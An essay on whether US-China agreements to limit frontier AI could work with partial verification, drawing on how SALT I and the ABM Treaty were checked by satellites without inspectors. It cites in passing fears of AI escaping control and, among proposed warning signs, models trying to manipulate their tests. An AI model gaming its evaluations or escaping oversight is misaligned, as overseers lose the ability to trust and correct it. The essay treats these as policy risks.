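# Can AI restraint deals work with partial verification and intelligence?

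## Restraint deals, verification and how frontier AI is built

A restraint deal is an agreement between states to limit, slow or forgo some part of artificial intelligence (AI) development. A deal might cap the size of the largest AI systems, ban a single line of research, or require each side to finish certain safety tests before going further. These deals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the discussion is mainly about what Washington and Beijing could agree to.

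Cheating on such a deal could be hard to detect, because AI development happens inside guarded buildings, on machines that look much the same whatever they are computing. Many people therefore conclude that neither government could sign one without inspectors in the other's data centres. Others think less verification would be enough. Their main precedent is a pair of nuclear arms agreements, SALT I and the ABM Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Each country checked the other's compliance with satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors on the ground. Whether something similar could work for AI depends on what outsiders can see of its development, which depends on how developers build the systems.

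### Monitoring, verification and inspection

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the other side is doing. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the other side is keeping the agreement. People often use the two words as synonyms, but they should be kept distinct.

Two neighbours who share a well agree to stop watering their lawns from it during a drought. One of them looks out of an upstairs window every morning and sees that the grass next door is still green. This is monitoring, and it doesn't yet show whether the neighbour has broken the agreement. The neighbour may be running a sprinkler at night, or may be emptying bathwater onto the lawn. The bathwater also comes from the well, but perhaps the agreement wasn't meant to cover it. Verification means working out which of these is happening and whether it breaks the agreement. A better view from the window would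 help detect a sprinkler, but it wouldn't settle whether bathwater counts, because the wording of the agreement is unclear.

The view from the window corresponds to what arms control negotiators call national technical means (NTM), which a state uses to monitor another remotely, without entering its territory. Examples include satellites, radars and signal interception. Going next door to read the water meter corresponds to on-site inspection, in which a state admits the other side's people or instruments to its facilities. On-site inspection requires the inspected state's consent, while remote monitoring does not. Spies and informants can also provide evidence, but the term NTM does not usually cover them.

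Suppose, finally, that the neighbour has two lawns and the window overlooks only the front one. The watching neighbour then has partial verification, which would catch some violations but miss others, as everyone involved knows. All verification is partial to some degree, even on-site inspection, so the dispute over AI is about how much a state can safely miss.

### How developers build a frontier model

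A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer combines these numbers with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. Building a model means finding good values for the numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, most of them descended from graphics processors. A developer installs tens of thousands of them or more in data centres, which are large buildings with a heavy electricity supply and cooling equipment. Fast cables connect the chips so that thousands can work on one model at once. In AI, "compute" means both the processing these chips do and the stock of chips.

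The first long stage is pretraining. The model receives a passage of text and predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it is not yet very good at carrying out tasks.

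In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts problems such as solving a maths question or fixing a software bug. An automatic checker or a second model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this stage to teach models to reason in steps and to work on their own for long stretches. Much of the computation goes into running the model to produce attempts, and the rest goes into updating its parameters.

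Running a finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed while the chips compute outputs. One answer takes very little computation, but serving a large public takes data centres full of chips, often the same kind used for training. Developers also use inference when they have their own models write code and run experiments for the next model. A finished model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it to other machines.

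The usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the pretraining stage is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the program works out the correction. Inference needs only the first two. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.)

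Pretraining a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 chips would finish in about 17 days and 1,000 chips in a little under six months. The total is the same either way, because FLOP measures the amount of computation and not its speed. It also doesn't measure capability, since a developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same FLOP. Even so, a single total is convenient to write into law, and many proposed AI rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rules apply.

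### Why rivals want checks

Each government's basic fear is that it will restrain itself while the other side races ahead. The fear is strongest when a government thinks the prize is decisive, because it would then consider a deal that only it keeps worse than no deal. The US and Chinese governments both take this view of AI, at least in public. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) cites President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology.

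The worse it would be for a government to be left behind, the more evidence it will want that the other side will keep a deal before it holds back, and monitoring provides that evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race by both sides at 1, and holding back alone at 0. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the other side will keep the deal. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice if *p* is above one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −8 instead of 0, *p* must be above nine in ten.

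This assumes a government that would prefer mutual restraint to winning. If racing alone is worth 4 to it and mutual restraint is still worth 3, racing is the better choice at every value of *p*. Reassurance is useless with such a government. Checks can still matter, because they raise the chance that the other side discovers the cheating and drops its own restraint, leaving the cheater with 1 instead of the 4 it hoped for.

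It is debatable which case fits Washington and Beijing, but some official statements suggest the second. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

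Checks also help the state that submits to them. A government that is keeping its word has no other way to prove it, and without proof it may be accused of cheating, or a rival may retaliate for a violation that never happened. But an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is obeying the rules may also learn its owner's secret training methods or steal the model weights.

Some engineers hope to get round this with equipment that confirms one narrow fact and reveals nothing else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* suggests confirming that a set of chips is doing only inference and no training, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo makes this kind of equipment, so its confidence that the job is possible deserves some scepticism until its pilot systems have results. The equipment would also sit on the host's own racks, which makes it a form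 of on-site inspection, with instruments in place of people. In its report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government pursue verification hardware through a public-private consortium. It separately recommends that intelligence agencies develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", which is in effect NTM for data centres.

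### The political setting in late 2026

The immediate prompt for this discussion was a letter of 28 July 2026, in which staff of the main AI companies, more than 1,300 of them by IFP's count, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signers left open whether and when anyone should use these tools.

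They were concerned about the automation of AI research. If models can do the work of the people who build them, each generation could speed up the next. The letter claimed that companies are close to fully automating their research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good way to address those risks. IFP pointed out that the letter gave no specific justification for any of these claims, and IFP's report is largely an attempt to supply or test such justifications.

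The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032. In one open-ended safety research project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget. The evidence is mixed on the most important point, which is whether any of this is making AI improve faster yet. Anthropic's recent Mythos models are on a steeper trend on Anthropic's own benchmarks, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI had found no speed-up as of August 2026.

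IFP had to rely more on argument than on measurement for the second claim. It described three dangers: new abilities in fields such as biology that help attackers before defenders can prepare, models that improve faster than their makers' methods for controlling them, and a widening gap in power between a company with the best internal models and everyone else. It judged these dangers plausible but hard to evaluate.

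IFP called "pacing" a vague term that could cover many policies, and proposed a conditional version. Governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what level. If a company exceeded that level, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety work or to putting existing AI to use. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. Several prominent figures, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, have said they would support managing the pace of development. Amodei has also argued for pacing in an essay.

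The governments have moved more slowly than the letter's signers wanted. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Officials from the two countries held a dialogue on AI shortly before the Washington summit (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Trump, meanwhile, was lowering expectations, saying of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

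The September summit produced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American text beside the Chinese State Council's, which still used the term "AI".

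According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Export controls like these limit AI development, but one state imposes them on another, so there is no promise to verify.

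The Shenzhen meeting followed on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent described a more definite result the next day, an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In his account, carried by AsiaOne, the understanding covers "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" operations at another. The second version would not cover a good deal of autonomous warfare. Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Xi and President Joe Biden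 had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, so a country could honour them fully while training models of any size.

Two weeks before Shenzhen, Lonergan classed the September measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to enter a crisis by accident. She argued that they were not arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI development and came with no verification or enforcement. Her judgment still largely holds after Shenzhen. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement limiting AI development. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne listed tariffs as the unfinished business.

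## The argument premise by premise, and the standard of adequacy it rests on

Any binding limit on AI development would raise the question of how much checking is enough. Those who think Washington and Beijing could manage without inspectors rely on an argument with five premises, although few of them spell out all five:

1. Verification exists to protect the benefits of a deal, not to catch every breach.
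2. Only large violations threaten those benefits.
3. Large violations leave signs that the other side can see without access to the violator's facilities.
4. The other side detects those signs early enough to respond.
5. The prospect of detection and response deters cheating.

The conclusion is that two rivals can safely make a restraint deal with only partial verification, using NTM and other intelligence.

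Premises 1 and 2 set a standard that a person can accept or reject while knowing very little about AI. Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims about the particular thing a deal limits, so they could be true of missile silos and false of training runs. Premise 5 concerns how governments behave when they expect the other side to find out.

The argument still has some value if premise 5 is false. A state would cheat, its rival would notice in time and respond, and the deal would probably collapse, but the rival would not have lost much by signing it. It would be worse if premise 4 were false, because the rival might then learn of the breach too late to do anything about it.

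The word "large" is also ambiguous. In premise 2, a large violation is one that greatly affects the balance between the two sides. In premise 3, it is one that takes a lot of equipment, people and space. For nuclear missiles the two meanings nearly coincide, because a superpower gains little from one hidden missile, and hundreds of them need factories, transport and launch sites. With AI, a small operation may have a large effect. If a deal banned research into much more efficient ways of training models, a dozen researchers with a modest number of chips might break it and change the balance. The argument covers only violations that are large in both senses.

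### A version from 1979

The Mershon Center's short paper *SALT II* (1979) comes close to stating the whole argument. President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the SALT II treaty, the successor to SALT I, in June 1979. The paper is in the CIA's online reading room, but it is not an intelligence assessment. Thomas Milburn, a professor of psychology and public policy at Ohio State University, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral student in political science, wrote it as testimony for a mock Senate hearing. An Ohio arms control seminar staged the hearing that June, and Senator John Glenn, a member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attended.

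Milburn and Watman assumed that the United States wanted verification in the treaty because it did not trust the Soviets, so Soviet untrustworthiness was no objection. Milburn and Watman then argued for something very like premise 1. They reasoned that no judge has power over two superpowers, so the United States would gain nothing by proving a technical breach, and verification had no value apart from that of SALT itself.

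For premise 2, they described what did matter. The worst case was a breakout, meaning a secret programme to develop weapons and suddenly deploy them in strategically significant numbers. They also wanted warning of smaller but still significant behaviour, including trends suggesting that the Soviets meant to abandon the treaty's limits. This second category is important because a series of breaches can add up to a significant one even if each is too small to matter alone.

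Their case for premises 3 and 4 rested on how long and complicated a weapons programme is. A new weapon goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment. They rated the American ability to detect secret work as fair to excellent at every stage except research. They calculated that even if the United States had only a 50% chance of detecting secret work at each of the other four stages, the Soviets would get through all four unseen about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A major programme also took at least ten years, which left plenty of time to respond.

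Multiplying the four chances assumes they are independent. They probably would not be, since a government that has managed to hide its testing is likely to be good at hiding its production too. For AI, the bigger difficulty is that the calculation leaves out research. That omission was reasonable for missiles, because a design on paper threatens nobody until someone builds it, but in AI the gap between a research result and a working system can be much shorter.

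They also set a low standard of evidence, under which the United States did not need proof beyond reasonable doubt to act on a suspicion. It could ask the Soviets for an explanation and learn something from whether the answer was helpful or evasive. If the answer was bad, it could demand a correction, warn that it was watching, or threaten to break the same limit itself. Premise 5 depends on these responses because detection alone does not penalize the cheater.

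### Two claims that resemble the argument

The five premises are meant to show that the checks are good enough to rely on. This is a much stronger claim than that some verification is better than none, which almost everyone would accept but which doesn't show that a deal is worth signing. Suppose a government should prefer restraint only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to comply. Satellite pictures that raise its estimate of compliance from 20% to 40% are an improvement, but it should still refuse the deal.

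Even the weaker claim, that partial verification is better than none, can fail. A government that closely monitors some of a rival's AI activity may stop worrying about the rest, and end up worse off than if it had no monitoring and knew it couldn't see what the rival was doing.

The claim at the other extreme is that a deal without airtight checks is worthless. This is true only if one undetected breach, however small, could wipe out the deal's benefits. An AI agreement could be like that, such as a ban on building a system that would give its first owner a permanent lead. Premise 2 would not help there, because every successful violation would be a large one, and the adequacy standard would itself require nearly airtight checks.

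Applied as a general rule, though, the claim would also rule out deals with inspectors. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) wanted far stricter verification than the United States had accepted in the 1970s. But he conceded that even a right to inspect any suspicious site at short notice might not be enough, because the Soviet Union was vast, medium-range missiles were small, and a factory making them could pass for an ordinary industrial plant.

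### Adequate and effective verification

In Dewey's account, Harry Truman's government demanded "foolproof" verification measures in 1950, through on-site inspection. By the late 1960s, American officials believed that satellites and other remote monitoring had made Soviet secrecy much less valuable, and they began to discuss agreements that would have been unthinkable a decade or two earlier. Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter required "adequate" verification for the agreements of the 1970s.

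Milburn and Watman defined this as verification that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, defended SALT II on similar grounds in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in Scientific American in February 1979. According to the article's summary, the United States had ample NTM to detect any Soviet attempt to gain "a significant military advantage" by breaking the treaty. This claim covers only cheating that would bring such an advantage.

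The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Dewey called this a more stringent test that emphasized on-site inspection. The administration had decided that SALT II and a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests both failed this test.

In 1988, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's senior arms control advisers, defined effective verification for the Senate, which was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side's inspectors into the other's facilities. Nitze said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively and so deny the other side the benefit of it.

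As a definition, this hardly differs from "adequate" verification, the standard it was supposed to replace. Both require the United States to detect significant violations in time, but not to catch every violation. Nitze stresses that the response must cancel the cheater's gain, while Milburn and Watman stress that the risk of discovery must deter the cheater. But Milburn and Watman also wanted enough warning for the United States to protect itself, and Nitze's standard would also deter cheating, because a cheater who expects to gain nothing has little reason to cheat.

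Milburn and Watman disagreed with Dewey about which evidence met the test, though each side could have used the other's definition and kept its own conclusion. Milburn and Watman thought ambiguous evidence was useful because it gave the United States grounds to ask questions. Dewey thought ambiguity was perhaps the greatest weakness of NTM. Most evidence of possible violations was sketchy, he argued, and analysts were reluctant to call something a violation without proof, which satellites were unlikely to provide.

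The weapons had changed as well. SALT limited missile launchers, which satellites could in theory count, and left warheads uncounted because nobody could verify their number without inspectors. By 1987 negotiators were dealing with mobile missiles that could hide in a tunnel or a medium-sized building. A government could apply the same standard throughout and still find satellites sufficient for counting launchers but insufficient for tracking mobile missiles. Whether NTM is "adequate" for an AI deal likewise depends on what the deal limits.

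Even for a particular deal, people will disagree about what counts as significant. The physicist Allan Krass discusses this in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book on verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. He describes adequacy as essentially political or subjective, and says groups with different interests are bound to interpret it differently. Better technology can't settle such a dispute, because it only determines what a government can see, and how much the government can safely miss is a judgement about risk.

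That leaves room for insincerity about verification. Krass cites the Reagan administration's position that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be unverifiable. Other analysts had made a strong case that it would be highly verifiable, and one study concluded that many of the officials concerned opposed any ban. Krass also quotes Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator of SALT I. President Nixon told Smith's team to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets were unlikely to accept inspection.

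It was also unclear whether Americans themselves would have welcomed inspectors. Krass quotes former CIA director William Colby, who doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. The managers of an AI laboratory might feel much the same about having Chinese engineers inspect it.

### Who argues this way about AI

Some people who now write about AI defend the adequacy standard. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which Panda wrote with James McKeon, draws on both men's experience of nuclear policy to warn against worst-case thinking. They argue that the more dangerous a technology is, the harder governments find it to stop thinking about the worst case. American planners never quite stopped fearing a Soviet surprise attack. In AI, the equivalent fears are that a superintelligent system will escape control and that a rival will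 cross some decisive threshold first. These fears do more harm when a government doesn't know what its rival can do.

On this view, even incomplete verification is useful, because it can rule out some of the alarming possibilities a government would otherwise have to plan for. This supports premise 1. It is also a reason to be careful with the objection "what if they hid it?", since a government without a deal faces the same question with less information.

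Panda and McKeon also complain that people writing about AI confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, chiefly to detect in good time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. In arms control verification, states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. This can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear tests.

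The IAEA's aim contains the same two tests as adequate verification, size and time, even though the IAEA has inspectors. This is good evidence for premises 1 and 2, because it suggests the standard was evidently not just an excuse American officials invented for treaties they couldn't inspect.

However, it is not evidence for premise 3, and Panda and McKeon are wary of nuclear analogies. They present their essay as a companion to one by Panda and Chris LaRoche on the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons. They also expect politics to be a bigger obstacle than technology, as it was in the nuclear case.

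Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, puts more weight on deterrence in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She regards perfect verification as impossible and argues that the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each government finds compliance the better strategy. Her position combines premises 1 and 5.

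She would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of development. Her possible signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in chip use.

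An outsider might be able to see the last of these, but the others happen inside a laboratory, and a rival would learn of them only from the developer, a spy or somebody admitted to the building. Wagman acknowledges that independent evaluators inside companies would help to solve the problem within the laboratory but not the one between strategic rivals. Her proposal therefore depends on premise 3 more than its emphasis on deterrence suggests.

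Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a less straightforward case. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps in September. Every frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He describes the evaluators as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. His model therefore starts with evaluators working inside the companies, whereas SALT depended on keeping inspectors out.

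According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), Amodei argues in his essay that any agreement with China would need strict verification, because China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States greatly restricted its own AI and China didn't follow. The same report says he wants any slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies.

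That condition affects premise 2, because a lead can make up for some weakness in verification. A country with a comfortable lead can tolerate more cheating, since its rival must cheat on a larger scale, or for longer, to catch up. But China, which would be agreeing to stay behind, would have no such protection if the United States cheated.

In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Li Yuhua says that Amodei compares a ceiling on the speed of frontier AI to SALT. The comparison would fit what the negotiations cover better than how compliance would be checked, given how much verification Amodei wants.

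He has since distanced himself further from proposals for a halt. At the end of November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still favoured coordination with China on safety, but alongside continued export controls. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if he thinks nobody can meet that condition. Either way, he supports pacing but has not endorsed the five-premise argument for deep limits.

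### Which premise each critic attacks

Chinese critics have reason to start with premise 1 and ask whose benefits verification protects. Li's commentary warns that a joint slowdown might rely on model testing, compute monitoring and third-party verification. American industry standards could then become the template for international rules and limit China's room to catch up. If China refused to join, others could accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety.

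The Soviet Union was similarly suspicious of controls. According to SIPRI, Soviet negotiators thought that verification without disarmament amounted to spying, and wanted to agree on the goal before discussing checks. In the late 1950s their ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. The Americans replied, in effect, that there was no point in shooting the bear if the skin would rot. Panda and McKeon take the American side, since they recommend doing the technical work now even if a political opening seems unlikely.

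Dewey attacked several premises at once. He listed assumptions that had justified the relaxed standards of the 1970s and called them all false. One was that secret violations brought only insignificant advantages. He replied that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, which challenges reliance on premise 2, because a rule that small breaches don't matter doesn't help if the actual breaches are large. He objected to premise 3 by rejecting the assumption that being able to monitor something is much the same as being able to detect cheating. He also complained that one forbidden radar had gone unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it, which bears on premises 3 and 4.

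Time is also the main worry in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which calls the history of arms control an inadequate model. It quotes Anthropic's observation that arrangements like the INF Treaty took decades to build, and that AI does not allow that much time. Strictly, this is an objection to waiting for inspectors, and relying on NTM is attractive partly because it avoids that wait. But the speed of AI also casts doubt on premise 4. A warning that comes a year after a breach is early for a ten-year missile programme, but may be useless if the next generation of models takes months to develop.

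Premise 5 attracts the most hostile criticism. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, published a paper in July claiming that Beijing "intends to cheat" on any AI limits, as the Soviets did on nuclear ones. It argues that American courts would make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. It also argues that China, because it is behind, would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), from the same institute, opposes AI arms control outright.

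An intention to cheat does not refute premise 5, though, because deterrence is meant to stop governments that want to cheat. To weaken the premise, a critic has to show that Beijing would cheat even if it expected discovery and a damaging response. Dewey made that kind of argument about Moscow when he wrote that the Soviets had faced almost no political or military penalty for breaking agreements, and that Americans could not agree on how to respond to the violations they had already found.

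## How SALT I and the ABM Treaty were verified without inspectors

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. SALT I (officially the "Interim Agreement") limited the missiles each country could fire at the other. The ABM Treaty limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are designed to shoot down such missiles. The two limits belong together because a country whose rival builds better defences will want more missiles to get through them.

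### What each agreement limited

The Interim Agreement was a five-year freeze on missile launchers. After 1 July 1972, neither side could start building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the land-based missiles that could reach the other country. Most of these launchers were silos, underground shafts that each held one missile. The agreement also capped the number of submarines and their launch tubes.

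| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ICBM launchers, finished or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its 1972 figure for submarine launchers only by scrapping one older launcher for each new one. The United States could retire 54 old ICBM launchers and put 54 more on submarines, keeping its total at 1,710.

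The agreement gave the Soviet Union higher missile limits, but the forces were unequal in other ways too. According to the State Department's account, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union was adding some 200 ICBMs a year during the talks, while the United States had added no strategic missiles since 1967. The United States led in long-range bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

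The ABM Treaty had no expiry date. It banned nationwide missile defences and let each side keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each site had to fit inside a circle 150 kilometres in radius and could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The capital site could have ABM radars in up to six complexes, each no more than three kilometres across, and the silo site could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones.

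In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. Neither gave up much. The Soviets had no interest in a site to defend missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, and Congress refused to pay for one around Washington.

### How the Americans gave up on inspectors

American negotiators had demanded on-site inspection since 1946, and the Soviets had usually dismissed it as spying. *The Faces of Verification* (1977), a conference paper by RAND analyst Robert Perry, traces how the American position changed. By 1965, some officials argued that the United States could check limits on missile launchers without entering Soviet territory. From July 1968, the government was privately ready to accept a deal on that basis, but it kept asking for inspectors until 1970, when the Soviets ruled them out.

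Like Colby, Perry doubted that the Americans would in the end have let Soviet officials go from silo to silo, tipping up nose cones to inspect the fittings inside.

### The verification clauses

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three short paragraphs, apart from the name of the agreement.

Under the first provision, each country "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance, in a way that fits "generally recognized principles of international law". Each government therefore collected its own evidence and drew its own conclusions. The text does not define these means or list the legal principles.

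The vagueness was a risk because the law on photographing a country from orbit was unsettled. In 1960 Soviet spokesmen had called it unlawful, but in 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev suggested using satellites instead of inspectors to check a nuclear test ban. During SALT the Soviets still distinguished permissible national means from espionage, and informally gave the American U-2 spy plane as an example of espionage. They never explained whether they objected to planes in their airspace or to the detail in the pictures.

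The Americans planned to put a statement on the record that current practices could continue. Soviet delegates first agreed to stay silent about it, then said in February 1972 that they would reply that the article was adequate as it stood. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran American spy satellites, recorded the resulting split in Washington in a memo, *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972). The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that current practices were legal, and the Secretary of Defense's office wanted a formal American statement. The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred to leave the matter alone. The memo warned that without a statement the Soviets could later challenge satellites, or listening stations in third countries. The published statements that accompany the ABM Treaty do not include one on this point, so the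 Americans seem to have left the matter alone.

The second paragraph forbids interfering with the other side's NTM, so long as they operate lawfully, as the first paragraph requires. Destroying a satellite that was checking the agreements would plainly break this rule. *Arms control and satellites*, a history in The Space Review based on declassified files, points out that it was less clear whether developing anti-satellite weapons would break it.

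The third paragraph forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM, but it does not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". For example, a shipyard that had always fitted out submarines under a roof could continue to do so, even though the roof blocked the view from above, but building a new roof to hide the work would break the rule. Without this exception, each country would have had to redesign its factories and shipyards so that the other's cameras could see the work.

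The exception was also an obvious loophole. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed that the article applied to the fitting out and berthing of submarines. Perry called the exception a "grandfather clause" and reported an American view that the Soviets had taken unfair advantage of it.

Together, the paragraphs required little of a government. It had to leave the other side's equipment alone and avoid adding to the obstacles that already existed, but it did not have to show the other side anything.

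### What the tools could see

The main tool was the photographic satellite. American satellites dropped their film to Earth in capsules, so analysts saw each picture days or weeks after it was taken. That was fast enough to monitor silos and submarines, which take far longer to build.

The first successful series of reconnaissance satellites, CORONA, began in 1960. It covered huge areas in low resolution and could show buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks. GAMBIT, from 1963, photographed a few places in much more detail, and analysts used its pictures to help estimate things like a missile's range. HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, combined CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's level of detail. By 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviets had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA would have photographed any new ones.

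Pictures of a closed silo show little about how the missile inside performs, so the Americans also monitored test flights. A missile under test radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers on the ground, and anyone within range can record the signals. The United States recorded them from ground stations around the Soviet Union and from ships and aircraft near the places where the test warheads came down. In 1970 it also launched RHYOLITE, a satellite built to collect telemetry from space. Large radars could also track a missile in flight and measure its path. The ABM Treaty capped the power of most large radars of the relevant type outside the ABM sites, but the agreed statements that accompany it exempt radars used as NTM.

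Other satellites picked up the signals of Soviet radars. In a 1970 study, a contractor that worked on these satellites expected photographs to give the first sign of more Soviet ABM sites, because launch sites and their support buildings take up space. It expected intercepted signals to be better at revealing improvements in quality, such as a new kind of radar or a new way of operating an old one.

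Perry wrote five years after the signing that NTM could generally confirm limits on the numbers of specified weapons and had some ability to detect significant changes in quality. Cloud, darkness, equipment failures and gaps between satellite passes reduced what they could detect. They could measure a missile's size up to a point, but size is a poor guide to its accuracy, the strength of its silo, or how quickly the crew could load another missile.

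The officials who ran the satellites were more cautious about verification than those who planned to rely on them. The Office of the Historian's *Sources for Foreign Relations, 1969–1972, Volume XXXII, Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* notes that the White House created a Verification Panel in July 1969 to deliberate on SALT issues. In 1971, an NRO officer complained that the studies under review tended to show "patent optimism regarding verification", and that other agencies were speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could do.

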